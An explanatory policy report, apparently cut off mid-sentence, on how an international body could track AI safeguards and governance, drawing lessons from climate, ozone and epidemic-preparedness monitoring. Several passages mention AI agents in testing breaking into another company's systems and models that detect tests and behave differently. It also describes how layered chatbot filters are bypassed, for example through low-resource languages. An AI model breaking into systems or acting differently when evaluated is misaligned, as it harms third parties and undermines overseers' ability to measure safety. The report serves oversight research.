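# How an international body can track technical and policy solutions to AI risk

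## What it means to track solutions to AI risk, and who does it now

Tracking solutions to AI risk means regularly recording, with the same method each time, which measures against the harms of AI exist, who has put them into practice and how well they work. Some of these harms are already common, such as AI-generated sexual abuse images and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Experts fear others from more capable systems, above all the loss of human control over those systems. The measures include filters inside chatbots, clauses in national laws and promises on company websites.

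The usual argument for giving this job to an international body is that AI systems and their failures cross borders. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) noted in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026) that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. The United Nations General Assembly set up the panel of 40 experts in 2025, though the idea behind it is a few years older.

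### The 2023 proposal

In October 2023, shortly before the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in England, the technology executives Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for "an IPCC for AI" in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023). Scientists on the IPCC, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, assess published climate research for governments and do no fundamental research themselves. Eight days later, the two men and five others, including Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, set out the design in more detail. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) gave the proposed body several tasks, including to "keep tabs on both technical and policy solutions".

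Suleyman and Schmidt wanted the panel to begin by only establishing facts, and to avoid acquiring any power to regulate or make policy. It would use agreed metrics and indicators where possible and help produce them where none existed. Companies would report to the panel because they trusted it, and it would protect their intellectual property in return. If a company withheld full access, the panel would still gather everything public into one reliable record. Suleyman and Schmidt thought that by doing no primary research and making no policy proposals, the panel would avoid the conflicts of interest that come with a more active role.

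The proposal barely covers solutions, however. Nearly all the questions that the article lists for the panel concern the models: which ones exist, what they can do, what risks they carry, who is deploying them, and where they might be in three years. None covers which safeguards a developer uses or whether a law has changed anyone's behaviour. Doing no primary research is also in some tension with helping to produce missing indicators, since somebody has to design and run a test before there is a number to compile. Suleyman and colleagues partly addressed this by expecting a network of safety institutes to do research directly, while the panel spread validated results and pointed out questions that needed more study. That division of labour still looks sensible, though the quality of the panel's record of solutions would depend on the testing that others choose to do.

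### Assessing risks, tracking responses, verifying compliance

Governments can want a body that studies AI to assess risks, track responses or verify compliance, and public debate tends to conflate these three tasks. If the worry is that a chatbot could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, assessing the risk means estimating how much the chatbot helps and how bad the result could be. Tracking responses means finding out how many leading developers block such help, how often the block fails, and whether it fails less often than a year ago. Verifying compliance means checking whether a particular company, before releasing a particular model, ran the test that an agreement required.

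*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) drew part of this distinction early. It listed eight functions that international bodies might perform, grouping consensus building on opportunities and risks with scientific research, and compliance monitoring (through audits, evaluations, certificates and licences) with rulemaking and enforcement. A commission comparable to the IPCC would build consensus, and a separate governance organisation comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency might monitor compliance. The list does not include tracking responses as a separate function. Consensus building comes closest because it includes understanding possible strategies for reducing the risks, but this does not extend to knowing which strategies people have adopted and what resulted.

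Inspecting and tracking require different powers. An inspector needs an agreement to check compliance against, a right of access, and some consequence for a breach. A body that tracks responses can start without any of these, but it then depends on cooperation, and a company that expects its answers to lead to a penalty has a reason to share less. This is presumably part of why the 2023 paper proposed an organisation that all major actors would feel comfortable sharing information with. The weakness of this arrangement is that a finding such as "most developers use output filters" doesn't show whether any particular developer uses them.

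Recent calls for new institutions have mostly concerned compliance. In October 2026, about 400 scientists asked for an international body that would oversee standards for containing AI models with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry of serious security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), a news agency's summary of a Reuters story. The signatories argued that voluntary commitments by industry were not enough. Six large companies had signed such commitments at the White House a month earlier, with no formal means of enforcement. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risk with "independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Both are requests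 rather than descriptions of a working system. The proposed incident registry would also help with tracking, because incidents are among the few direct signs that a safeguard has failed.

### Technical measures, policy responses and layers of defence

A technical measure, or safeguard, is a method that developers build into or around an AI system to prevent or limit harm. One example is training a chatbot to decline requests for scam emails, such as one that poses as a bank to trick a pensioner into giving up a password.

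A policy response is a law, regulation, standard, treaty or company commitment meant to reduce AI risk. For example, European Union law will require companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. If software for sorting job applications systematically rejected women, that rule could oblige its supplier to report it.

Technical and policy solutions overlap a good deal, since a law may require a safeguard and a company may promise one. For both, a tracker has to distinguish adoption (someone has decided on the measure), implementation (people carry it out in practice) and effect (it reduces harm). A company can announce protection against scam emails and switch it on for all its users, while pensioners lose as much money as before because the scammers have moved to another product.

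Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. Engineers call the use of several layers "defence in depth", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes it as a core principle of risk management. In a chatbot, a first filter might read the user's request and block it if it looks dangerous. If the request gets through, the model may refuse because of its safety training. If the model answers anyway, a second filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Other monitors look for signs of danger across several exchanges, such as a user asking for a dangerous recipe one harmless-looking step at a time.

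Suppose the two filters and the model each miss one dangerous request in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous request in a thousand gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). But their mistakes are usually related. The UN Panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. If the filters have the same weakness, a request in such a language may pass every layer, and the true figure could be closer to one in ten than to one in a thousand.

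A list of the layers of safeguards a developer uses is weak evidence of how safe the product is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers have made progress with layered systems, but that attackers who try to get around the safeguards still succeed at a high rate, and that some safeguards have far more real-world evidence behind them than others. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, may lack the outer layers altogether, because the developer no longer controls the computer they run on.

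Layers of protection can also sit outside the product. After AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026, Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, pointed to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, which manage danger through incident reports and independent scrutiny as well as layered safeguards. Lu said in the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that AI needs assurance at the level of the whole system, meaning the AI and everything around it. A tracker therefore has to follow the protection that a deployed system gives as a whole, and cover separate filters only as parts of it.

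### Why one assessment is not monitoring

An assessment is an expert judgement of what the evidence shows at one time, while monitoring is repeated observation of the same things by the same method. The difference matters when judging whether the situation is improving.

Suppose one report finds that attackers defeat the safeguards of leading chatbots in 40% of attempts, and the next year's report finds 20%. The safeguards may have improved, or the second team of testers may have been less skilled, had two hours instead of two days, or left out the weakest products. Readers cannot tell which unless the tests follow a fixed procedure. A review of published research is especially prone to this problem because it depends on whatever studies other people happened to carry out since the last review.

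Comparable series do exist for the abilities of AI systems. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) showed that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. These scores can be compared because the questions stayed the same. The Panel's central warning, on the page that presents its *Preliminary Report*, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of capabilities. But the benchmark scores that open the report's chapter of evidence measure only the growth of capabilities, not the progress of safeguards. The warning may well be right, but it rests more on expert judgement than on a measured trend in safeguards.

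Keeping the same method creates a problem because AI tests become less informative over time. According to the UN Panel, models memorise published answers, scores reach the top of the scale, and some models can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. A monitoring body therefore has to replace its tests occasionally while keeping results comparable over time, for example by running the old and new tests side by side for a while.

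### Who reports on solutions now

The UN Panel comes closest to the 2023 proposal. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and its reports are meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing any. It covers only the non-military domain and looks at benefits as well as risks. It plans annual reports, with shorter thematic briefs in between. The July 2026 report was preliminary, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) announced at its launch that the first comprehensive report would follow in 2027, to inform a meeting of governments in New York that May. On solutions, the preliminary report describes methods for testing AI and for looking inside models, and it surveys governance instruments, including binding laws, technical standards, codes of ethics and voluntary commitments by developers. The first brief, in September 2026, dealt with the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident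 and reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers, without recommending any.

The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) is older and narrower. The governments at Bletchley commissioned it, and it covers general-purpose AI, the kind behind the well-known chatbots. According to Bengio (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a representative to its advisory panel, while the experts kept full discretion over the content. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. Two shorter Key Updates came out between them because, as Bengio wrote in the foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025), the field moves too quickly for a single yearly publication. The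 *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (2025) was entirely about technical safeguards and risk management, which makes it the closest thing so far to a periodic international report on solutions. Australia's Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025) describes the series as making no specific policy recommendations, which is also true of the UN Panel's work. The Safety Report and the UN Panel are not independent sources, because Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, and the UN Panel cites the Safety Report for some of its main statements about governance.

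The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, works more like a statistical office. It runs an AI Policy Observatory, which collects information on national policies, and maintains a database of AI incidents. It also occasionally examines how governments are responding to a particular problem. A 2024 OECD assessment of 23 countries, cited by the UN Panel, found that national strategies against disinformation were still the exception. This kind of tracking counts which countries have adopted a policy, but it doesn't show whether the countries with a strategy have less disinformation.

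Several governments have also set up AI safety or security institutes, public bodies with technical staff who test models, and these institutes have formed an international network. Their tests could supply the raw measurements that a panel lacks, but the UN Panel found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel also listed the network among several forums where developers, states and scientists meet, and judged each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc". Individual institutes do show interest in wider monitoring. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities, includes "AI ecosystem monitoring" as a separate topic, next to incident response. This is still a research topic at one institute, and not a service shared by the whole network.

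### The gap that the UN Panel reported

By July 2026 the UN Panel had inventoried more than 40 types of governance instruments at the level of companies, nations and international bodies. It found that they are fragmented and concentrated among corporations, and that their real-world effects are rarely measured. Some come with no measurement tools, and others measure only inputs, such as money and effort. For example, a company could report how many employees it had trained in AI ethics without showing whether its products had harmed fewer people. The Panel listed the effectiveness of governance instruments among the questions on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, and it warned that governance without effective measurement risks becoming symbolic.

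Some of the 40 types of instrument may work well, but nobody has measured them properly, so a government choosing between them has little evidence to go on. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because the UN Panel thinks that by the time it exists, it may be too late to act on it. The Panel has said it plans a thematic brief on governance instruments and how to evaluate their effectiveness. At the end of September 2026, the only brief on its website was about the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident.

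## How climate and ozone bodies monitor responses

Governments have monitored the world's responses to climate change and the thinning of the ozone layer for several decades. On climate, the IPCC assesses published research on what can be done, countries report on their own policies under the Paris Agreement of 2015, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' pledges with what is needed to meet the agreement's temperature goal. On ozone, a panel of technical experts advises on whether industry has workable substitutes for the chemicals that governments are phasing out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

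### The IPCC's assessment of options and policies

Working Group III of the IPCC covers mitigation, which means cutting greenhouse gas emissions or removing the gases from the air. Its latest full report, *Climate Change 2022: Mitigation of Climate Change*, has 278 authors from 65 countries and draws on more than 18,000 references.

Governments first agree on an outline and nominate experts. The IPCC's elected scientific leadership then picks the authors from these nominees. Other experts review the authors' first draft, and experts and governments both review the second. Separate review editors check that the authors have dealt with every comment. The 2022 report drew almost 60,000 comments.

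For each technical option, such as solar power or better insulation, IPCC authors estimate how many tonnes of emissions it could avoid by a given year and the cost per tonne. In 2022 they concluded that options costing $100 a tonne or less could cut global emissions by at least half of the 2019 level by 2030. Policies are harder to assess because the authors need studies that compare what happened with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. They could say fairly precisely that carbon taxes and emissions trading covered over 20% of global emissions by 2020, but they had only "medium confidence" that policies had avoided several billion tonnes of emissions a year. They choose such labels by weighing how much good evidence there is and how far the studies agree.

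Government delegates then go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line, with the authors in the room, and a sentence passes only when no government still objects. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters. Governments accept the long report as a whole and don't edit it.

This procedure makes it hard for a government to disown the findings later, but it can remove the most useful ones. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation for the 2014 report, described the approval session in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). Delegates deleted almost three quarters of the summary's text on that subject because they had to remove any sentence that made even one government uncomfortable. The evidence stayed in the chapter, which far fewer people read. Assessments of policies and treaties often embarrass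 governments, which assessments of technologies rarely do, so line-by-line approval probably weakens the tracking of policy responses more.

The IPCC is also slow. Eight years passed between the 2014 and 2022 mitigation reports, and the second covered only papers that journals had accepted by October 2021. The date of the next report is uncertain, which could complicate the review of global progress that governments have scheduled for 2028, according to National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*. Each cycle also brings new authors and a new outline, so the IPCC does very little monitoring, although it does a great deal of assessment.

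### National reports under the Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution. The agreement contains no penalty for missing a pledge, but its enhanced transparency framework requires countries to show one another what they are doing.

Each Party (a country or the European Union) submits a biennial transparency report with an inventory of its emissions, its progress towards its pledge on indicators it chose, its policies, and its projections of future emissions. Rich countries also report the money and technology they gave to poorer ones. All Parties fill in the same tables. The first reports were due by the end of 2024, though the least developed countries and small island states may report at their discretion, according to the UNFCCC secretariat's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article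 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026).

A team of experts, drawn from a roster of government nominees, then checks each report against the guidelines. The rules that governments adopted in 2018 forbid these reviewers to judge whether a country's pledge is ambitious enough, whether its policies are adequate, or whether a developing country was right to claim an exemption from a requirement. Next, other countries question the reporting government in writing and at a public session.

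The secretariat combines the reports into a synthesis, which feeds into the global stocktake, a review of countries' collective progress every five years. The first stocktake ended in Dubai in December 2023 with a call to move away from fossil fuels. WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026) cites the secretariat's finding that 90% of Parties said the stocktake had informed their new pledges. This figure is self-reported, and governments have good reason to say yes out of politeness.

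UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from the COP31 climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, gives the latest count of reports. By 19 November 2026, 140 Parties had submitted a first report, experts had completed 112 reviews, and 80 Parties had been questioned by their peers. The summit failed to agree on its planned "pact", according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), and the draft was not adopted. The Paris Agreement had 195 Parties in late 2025, according to Outlook India's *UNEP Warns World Still 'Off Track'* (2025), and the United States has since left. So about 55 first reports were missing almost two years after the deadline, and the second round was due on 31 December 2026.

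Most of the missing reports are probably from least developed countries and small island states. More than 70 countries fall into these groups, and only 27 of them had reported by June 2026. The 137 reports the secretariat had by October covered about 85% of global emissions, so the missing reports matter less than their number suggests.

The content of the reports is a bigger problem. In UNFCCC's *Biennial transparency reports and national inventory reports* (2025), the first synthesis, the secretariat counted almost 5,000 policies and actions that countries had "planned, adopted or implemented", a total that mixes intentions with laws in force. Emissions still rose between 2005 and 2021 among the reporting countries with usable data. Of the 79 Parties the secretariat could assess, 50 had made initial progress towards their 2030 targets, but the data stopped in 2022, three years before publication.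 Only 30 Parties supplied projections, and they accounted for less than a third of global emissions.

Many governments lack the staff to do better. Of the 66 developing countries in the first synthesis, 47 used at least one exemption. When the secretariat asked about difficulties in 2026, many governments said they had few trained staff, relied heavily on foreign consultants, and received funding project by project. They also lacked standard indicators for measuring progress towards their pledges. A group of Parties complained that the reporting software suited large emitters better than small islands. A few Parties sensibly concluded that a country should check what an indicator costs to collect before promising to report it.

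Even so, outsiders can use the common tables to compare countries. Elliott and two co-authors (2026) did this for the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, in *G20 Countries Have Submitted Climate Progress Reports for the First Time*. They asked whether members of the G20, the group of major economies, were delivering on their 2030 targets, and called the answer "sobering". Official reviewers look at one country at a time and are not allowed to call its policies inadequate, so blunter judgements have to come from outside the process.

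### How UNEP calculates the emissions gap

UNEP has published an Emissions Gap Report every year since 2010. It relies on research institutes to write the chapters. Staff of one of them, for example, co-led the chapter on national pledges in 2025, according to NewClimate Institute's *The Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). The central number is a subtraction:

emissions gap = projected emissions in a given year − emissions that the temperature goal allows in that year

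Both terms are in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. This unit measures methane and other greenhouse gases by the amount of carbon dioxide that would have a comparable warming effect.

The October 2026 edition, summarised in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), put global emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes. If countries carried out their new pledges in full, including the parts that depend on foreign help, emissions in 2035 would be about 15% lower, or 49.6 billion tonnes (58.4 × 0.85). On UNEP's most ambitious remaining path, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. That path requires a 45% cut, to 32.1 billion tonnes (58.4 × 0.55), which is about 17.5 billion tonnes below what the pledges would achieve. UNEP puts this gap at 16 billion, presumably because its modellers take middle values from many scenarios and don't start from rounded percentages.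 Keeping warming below 2°C requires a cut of only 24%, which by the same calculation leaves a gap of about 5 billion tonnes, compared with UNEP's figure of 6 billion.

A minister can understand this number without knowing any climate science. But either figure in the subtraction can change without anyone emitting less. UNEP's previous benchmark for 1.5°C assumed that steep cuts had begun in 2020. Those cuts did not happen, so in 2026 UNEP replaced the benchmark with a path that starts in 2025 and accepts a higher peak in temperature. Measured against the old benchmark, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes. Someone who saw only the headline figures might think the world had closed a third of the gap, when the target had become easier because countries had missed the earlier one. UNEP printed both figures, which is the right way to handle a change of method.

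The temperature projections need the same care. University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) lowered expected warming under full pledges from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C. Changes in method accounted for 0.1°C of the drop, and the coming US withdrawal was about to cancel another 0.1°C. In 2026 the projection rose back to 2.6°C. Anne Olhoff, one of the report's authors, attributed the rise to the US withdrawal and upward revisions of past emissions, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*.

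The gap between what countries have pledged and what their current policies will deliver appeared to shrink in 2026. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) explained that this was largely because UNEP had removed the US pledge from its calculations after the US withdrawal. Without a pledge to measure against, any US shortfall no longer counted towards the gap.

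Annual figures can also be too close together to show a trend. UNEP's estimate for 2025 was 0.1 billion tonnes below its 2024 estimate, with an uncertainty of ±5.5 billion tonnes, so UNEP declined to say whether emissions had peaked. Two UN bodies can also describe nearly the same pledges differently. The climate secretariat expects them to bring emissions 6–9% below the 2019 level by 2035, according to Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026), while UNEP expects 11–15% below the 2025 level. Much of the difference comes from the starting year, since emissions grew between 2019 and 2025.

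UNEP doesn't need governments to approve the text, which mattered for the 2025 edition. After the comment period had closed, the US government asked UNEP to remove the data about the United States. UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, called that "obviously impossible", according to e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, a repost of an Inside Climate News article. Under the IPCC's rules for its summary, a single determined government would have had much more power to get the data removed.

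### The Montreal Protocol's technology panel

The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. It requires governments to reassess its controls at least every four years. One panel of scientists advises them on the state of the ozone layer, and another on the effects of its loss. A third panel, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, deals with solutions. It assesses whether makers of refrigerators, fire extinguishers or asthma inhalers can do without a given chemical yet, and at what cost.

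Five committees do most of the work, divided by how the chemicals are used. They cover foams; refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps; fire suppression; medical products and industrial chemicals; and methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil. Many committee members work for companies that make or use the chemicals, and others come from universities and governments. They contribute knowledge that is rarely published in journals, such as how a new coolant behaved in a factory trial. The panel reports on progress every year and publishes a full assessment every four years. Governments use the reports when deciding on controls but do not edit them.

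A committee needs more than proof that a substitute works in a laboratory before calling it ready, because the substitute may still be too expensive for some companies to use. Cyclopentane, for instance, can replace the banned gas CFC-11 in making insulating foam. But it is highly flammable, so manufacturers have to buy safety equipment, which a large refrigerator factory can afford more easily than a small workshop.

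The panel's most original feature is perhaps how it handles governments' requests for exemptions. Under criteria from 1992, a use of a banned chemical is essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and if no feasible and acceptable alternative exists. The government requesting the exemption must justify it, specifying the amounts and the efforts made to find alternatives. The relevant committee examines the request, the panel recommends a decision, and all the member governments decide together. Such exemptions allowed people with asthma to keep using CFC inhalers for years after the general ban in rich countries, until manufacturers had brought replacements through safety trials.

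Requests for methyl bromide exemptions went through a similar procedure with a different test, which included whether a lack of the gas would seriously disrupt a market. Governments approved exemptions for about 16,000 tonnes for 2005, when the ban took effect in developed countries, and for well under 100 tonnes a year by the early 2020s. The requests also served as monitoring data, because each one showed where a substitute was still failing, and the shrinking total showed how quickly users were finding substitutes that worked.

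The danger of relying on industry experts is that an employee of a chemical company may judge a rival's product unready, or judge their own employer's product ready before it is. The panel's terms of reference require members to disclose their interests and to stay out of some discussions, and the committees mix producers with customers and competitors who can contradict them. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives these technical assessments much of the credit for the treaty's success, partly because the experts solved practical problems for one another during the assessments. The committees judge whether a substitute is ready, but they don't check whether every factory uses it.

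### How measurements of the air exposed unreported CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas that was once commonly used to blow bubbles into insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, each government reports every year how much of each controlled chemical its industry produced, imported and exported. Nobody inspected factories on behalf of the treaty. The government reports showed world production of CFC-11 close to zero since 2006, and a complete ban applied in all countries from 2010.

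Scientists could check the total without visiting any factory, because CFC-11 has no known natural source, spreads around the whole atmosphere and breaks down at a known rate, over about 50 years. The check is an accounting identity:

emissions in a year = change in the amount in the air + amount that broke down

Suppose the air holds 100 units of the gas. The gas has a lifetime of 50 years, so about 2 units break down each year. If the amount in the air falls by 2 in a year, nobody is emitting any. If it falls by only 1, then 1 unit was emitted that year. Some emissions were expected, since old refrigerators and foam in buildings slowly leak the gas, but these leaks should decline over time.

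In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the decline of the gas in the air had slowed by about half after 2012. From this they calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. They judged that innocent explanations, such as a change in air circulation or the demolition of old buildings, could not account for all of the increase. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which pointed to a source in the north. At a station in Hawaii, the CFC-11 arrived with other pollutants typical of eastern Asia.

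The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then telephoned and visited foam companies in China. *Blowing It* (2018) reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made good foam. Governments asked the technology panel for its view. Its task force concluded in 2019 that leaks from old products could not explain the rise and that new production for insulating foam was the most likely cause.

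Locating the source of the emissions required measurements taken closer to it. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) used readings from stations on Jeju Island in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where the wind sometimes arrives from the Chinese mainland. It ran weather models backwards from each spike in the readings and estimated that annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This rise explained at least 40–60% of the global increase.

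Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and shut down illegal production. Montzka and colleagues reported in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018–2019* (2021) that global emissions had fallen back to about their average for 2008–2012. Scientists could use the same instruments to detect the breach and to confirm that it had been corrected, so they did not have to rely on the government's word alone for either.

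The case also shows the limits of even a very good monitoring system. Scientists published evidence of the rise about five years after it began, because a small change in a large and slowly shrinking quantity takes time to detect. They never located the source of some of the increase. Large parts of the world have no station near enough to detect regional emissions, and if the illegal workshops had been in one of those areas, scientists would have known that somebody was cheating but not where.

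### What carries over to AI

The ozone panel's committees are the closest model for tracking technical safeguards. Like a committee on foam, a committee on AI filters that block requests for help with biological weapons could ask whether the filter works outside the laboratory, whether a small developer can get it, how much it costs, and how often it wrongly blocks biology students' questions. Engineers at AI companies know much of this but publish only some of it. Exemption requests are a less useful model, because a company needs permission to go without a safeguard only if a binding rule requires that safeguard.

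Judgements about AI safeguards can also go out of date faster than judgements about substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Cyclopentane makes foam as well today as when engineers first approved it, but a filter that stopped nearly every attack in January may fail in June, once people have shared a way around it. A committee on AI safeguards would therefore have to date each judgement and retest what it had already approved.

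National reporting would be easy to adapt for AI, but it would have the same problems. Common tables would let outsiders compare countries or companies, as Elliott did for the G20, but small states would struggle to fill them in. A count of 5,000 AI policies would be no better evidence of reduced harm than a count of 5,000 climate policies. UNEP's practice of giving a result under both the old and the new method would be at least as useful for AI, where tests become outdated faster than climate scenarios.

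The CFC-11 case suggests that outsiders can check publicly available AI products without relying on developers' reports. Researchers can send dangerous requests to a public chatbot and record its answers, much as a station on Jeju samples air from across the sea. They cannot do this with a model that a company uses only internally. Even public traces of AI are harder to attribute than CFC-11, which comes only from human production. Either a chatbot or a person could have written a given scam email, for example. Checks on what AI companies report therefore have to combine several kinds of evidence.

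The greatest difference is that AI has no equivalent of a tonne of emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whether it comes from a power station in Poland or a bus in Peru, so UNEP can add up emissions from the whole world. Blocking a thousand requests for scam emails is not equivalent to blocking a thousand requests for help making a pathogen, and neither count can be added to a law on deepfakes. Comparing greenhouse gases does require choosing a period, because a tonne of methane counts as roughly 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century but about 80 over 20 years. Once the period is chosen, the conversion can be calculated from physics, whereas no comparable calculation exists for converting a cyberattack into a fake video.

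A single "AI safety gap" can't be calculated without a common unit. Calculating a gap also requires a level that the goal allows, and governments have never agreed on a tolerable amount of AI-assisted fraud, let alone a tolerable chance of losing control over AI systems. They could still set narrower goals, such as every leading developer's chatbot withstanding a fixed set of attacks for a certain number of hours, and measure the gap for each goal separately.

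Climate bodies do something similar for the many things that can't be measured in tonnes. The UN climate secretariat tracked 96 social and economic indicators in its 2026 yearbook of climate action, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 reveals how climate risks outpace global action* (2026). It found progress on 44 and none on 19, and lacked enough data on the other 33, more than three decades after governments adopted the UN climate convention. A body tracking AI should expect a larger share of gaps in its early years, and should publish them alongside the results so that readers don't mistake missing data for an absence of problems.

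## How public health bodies monitor responses

Epidemic readiness has no common unit either, because it includes things as different as laboratories and quarantine laws. The World Health Organization (WHO) instead grades countries on fixed scales, both for their readiness and for their tobacco policies. It also counts new antibiotics at each stage of development. The readiness grades are the most ambitious of these systems, and COVID-19 gave researchers an unusual chance to compare them with what happened.

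### Two scores for epidemic readiness

The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among 196 states, require every government to maintain capacities such as laboratories that can identify a dangerous virus and a warning system that detects unusual clusters of illness. Governments must also report regularly on their progress.

States report their capacities to WHO through an annual self-assessment known as SPAR. The form WHO introduced in 2021 has 35 indicators grouped under 15 capacities. For each indicator, officials choose a level from 1 (limited or no capacity) to 5 (advanced or sustained capacity), according to *Progress on International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities in WHO's Western Pacific*. Each level is worth 20 points, so a country that puts its laboratories at level 4 scores 80 out of 100. Almost every state takes part, and 184 submitted scores for 2021.

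After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, a review committee advised WHO to stop relying on self-assessment alone, and WHO added the Joint External Evaluation (JEE) in 2016. The evaluation is voluntary, and WHO recommends one every four or five years. A government first scores itself. A team of outside experts then checks the documents, visits places such as hospitals, and reviews the evidence with local officials. The current edition covers 19 technical areas on a similar five-level scale, and the reports are public. Evaluations require political will, money and travel, and only three took place between January 2021 and June 2022.

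Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues (2026), all WHO staff, compared the two sets of scores in *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity*. They found 108 cases in which a country had completed both assessments in the same year, which gave them 1,445 pairs of matching indicators from 93 countries. On average, governments scored themselves 13 points higher than the outside experts scored them, or about two thirds of a level. The difference was more than 20 points for early-warning surveillance, emergency response and infection control in hospitals.

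The overall gap shrank from 20 points in 2016–2017 to 6 in 2022–2023. Bishowkarma and colleagues credit revisions to both forms, which brought their definitions closer together. That probably explains part of the change, but the early self-assessment form did not use five levels, so some of the original gap came from comparing different scales. The latest figure is also based on only 22 evaluations. A government that has just hosted outside evaluators may also copy their scores into its own report, which would make the two agree without making self-assessment more reliable in other years.

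The scores differed most for countries in the middle of the scale. A country without a working laboratory would struggle to justify level 5, but the difference between levels 3 and 4 is more open to interpretation. Bishowkarma and colleagues suggest that officials may give themselves credit for having a capacity, whereas outside experts want to see that it works. Even so, both scores mostly record which capacities a country has. WHO tests whether those capacities work through simulation exercises and reviews held after real emergencies. *Leveraging International Health Regulations (2005) to enhance health security* (Elhakim, Hamid and colleagues, 2025) classes these separately as functional assessments.

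### Whether the scores predicted COVID-19 deaths

The Global Health Security Index (GHS Index) appeared in October 2019, about two months before the first reports of COVID-19. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit, using public information about 195 countries. They grouped the first edition's 140 questions into 34 indicators and six categories, and gave each country an overall score from 0 to 100. The average score was 40.2. The United States scored highest, at 83.5, and later had one of the highest COVID-19 death rates among rich countries.

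In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) compared both scores with countries' outcomes in the first months of the pandemic. Countries with higher scores tended to report somewhat more deaths per million people, with a correlation of 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the JEE. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Better-prepared countries also did not detect the virus much sooner. Among the 26 countries that had detected cases imported from China by 20 February 2020, the most prepared group took a median of 26 days from the end of December, and the least prepared group, which had only two members, took 27. The expected number of infected air passengers explained far more of the difference in detection times. Haider and colleagues also noted that WHO designed the JEE to track one country's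 progress over time, not to rank countries.

Well-prepared countries looked worse than they were because their health systems recorded a larger share of COVID-19 deaths and their populations were older. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimated that high-income countries had reported about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, compared with about 9% in sub-Saharan Africa.

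A year earlier, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, had corrected for both distortions in 183 countries. They started from estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times, and calculated a ratio for each country:

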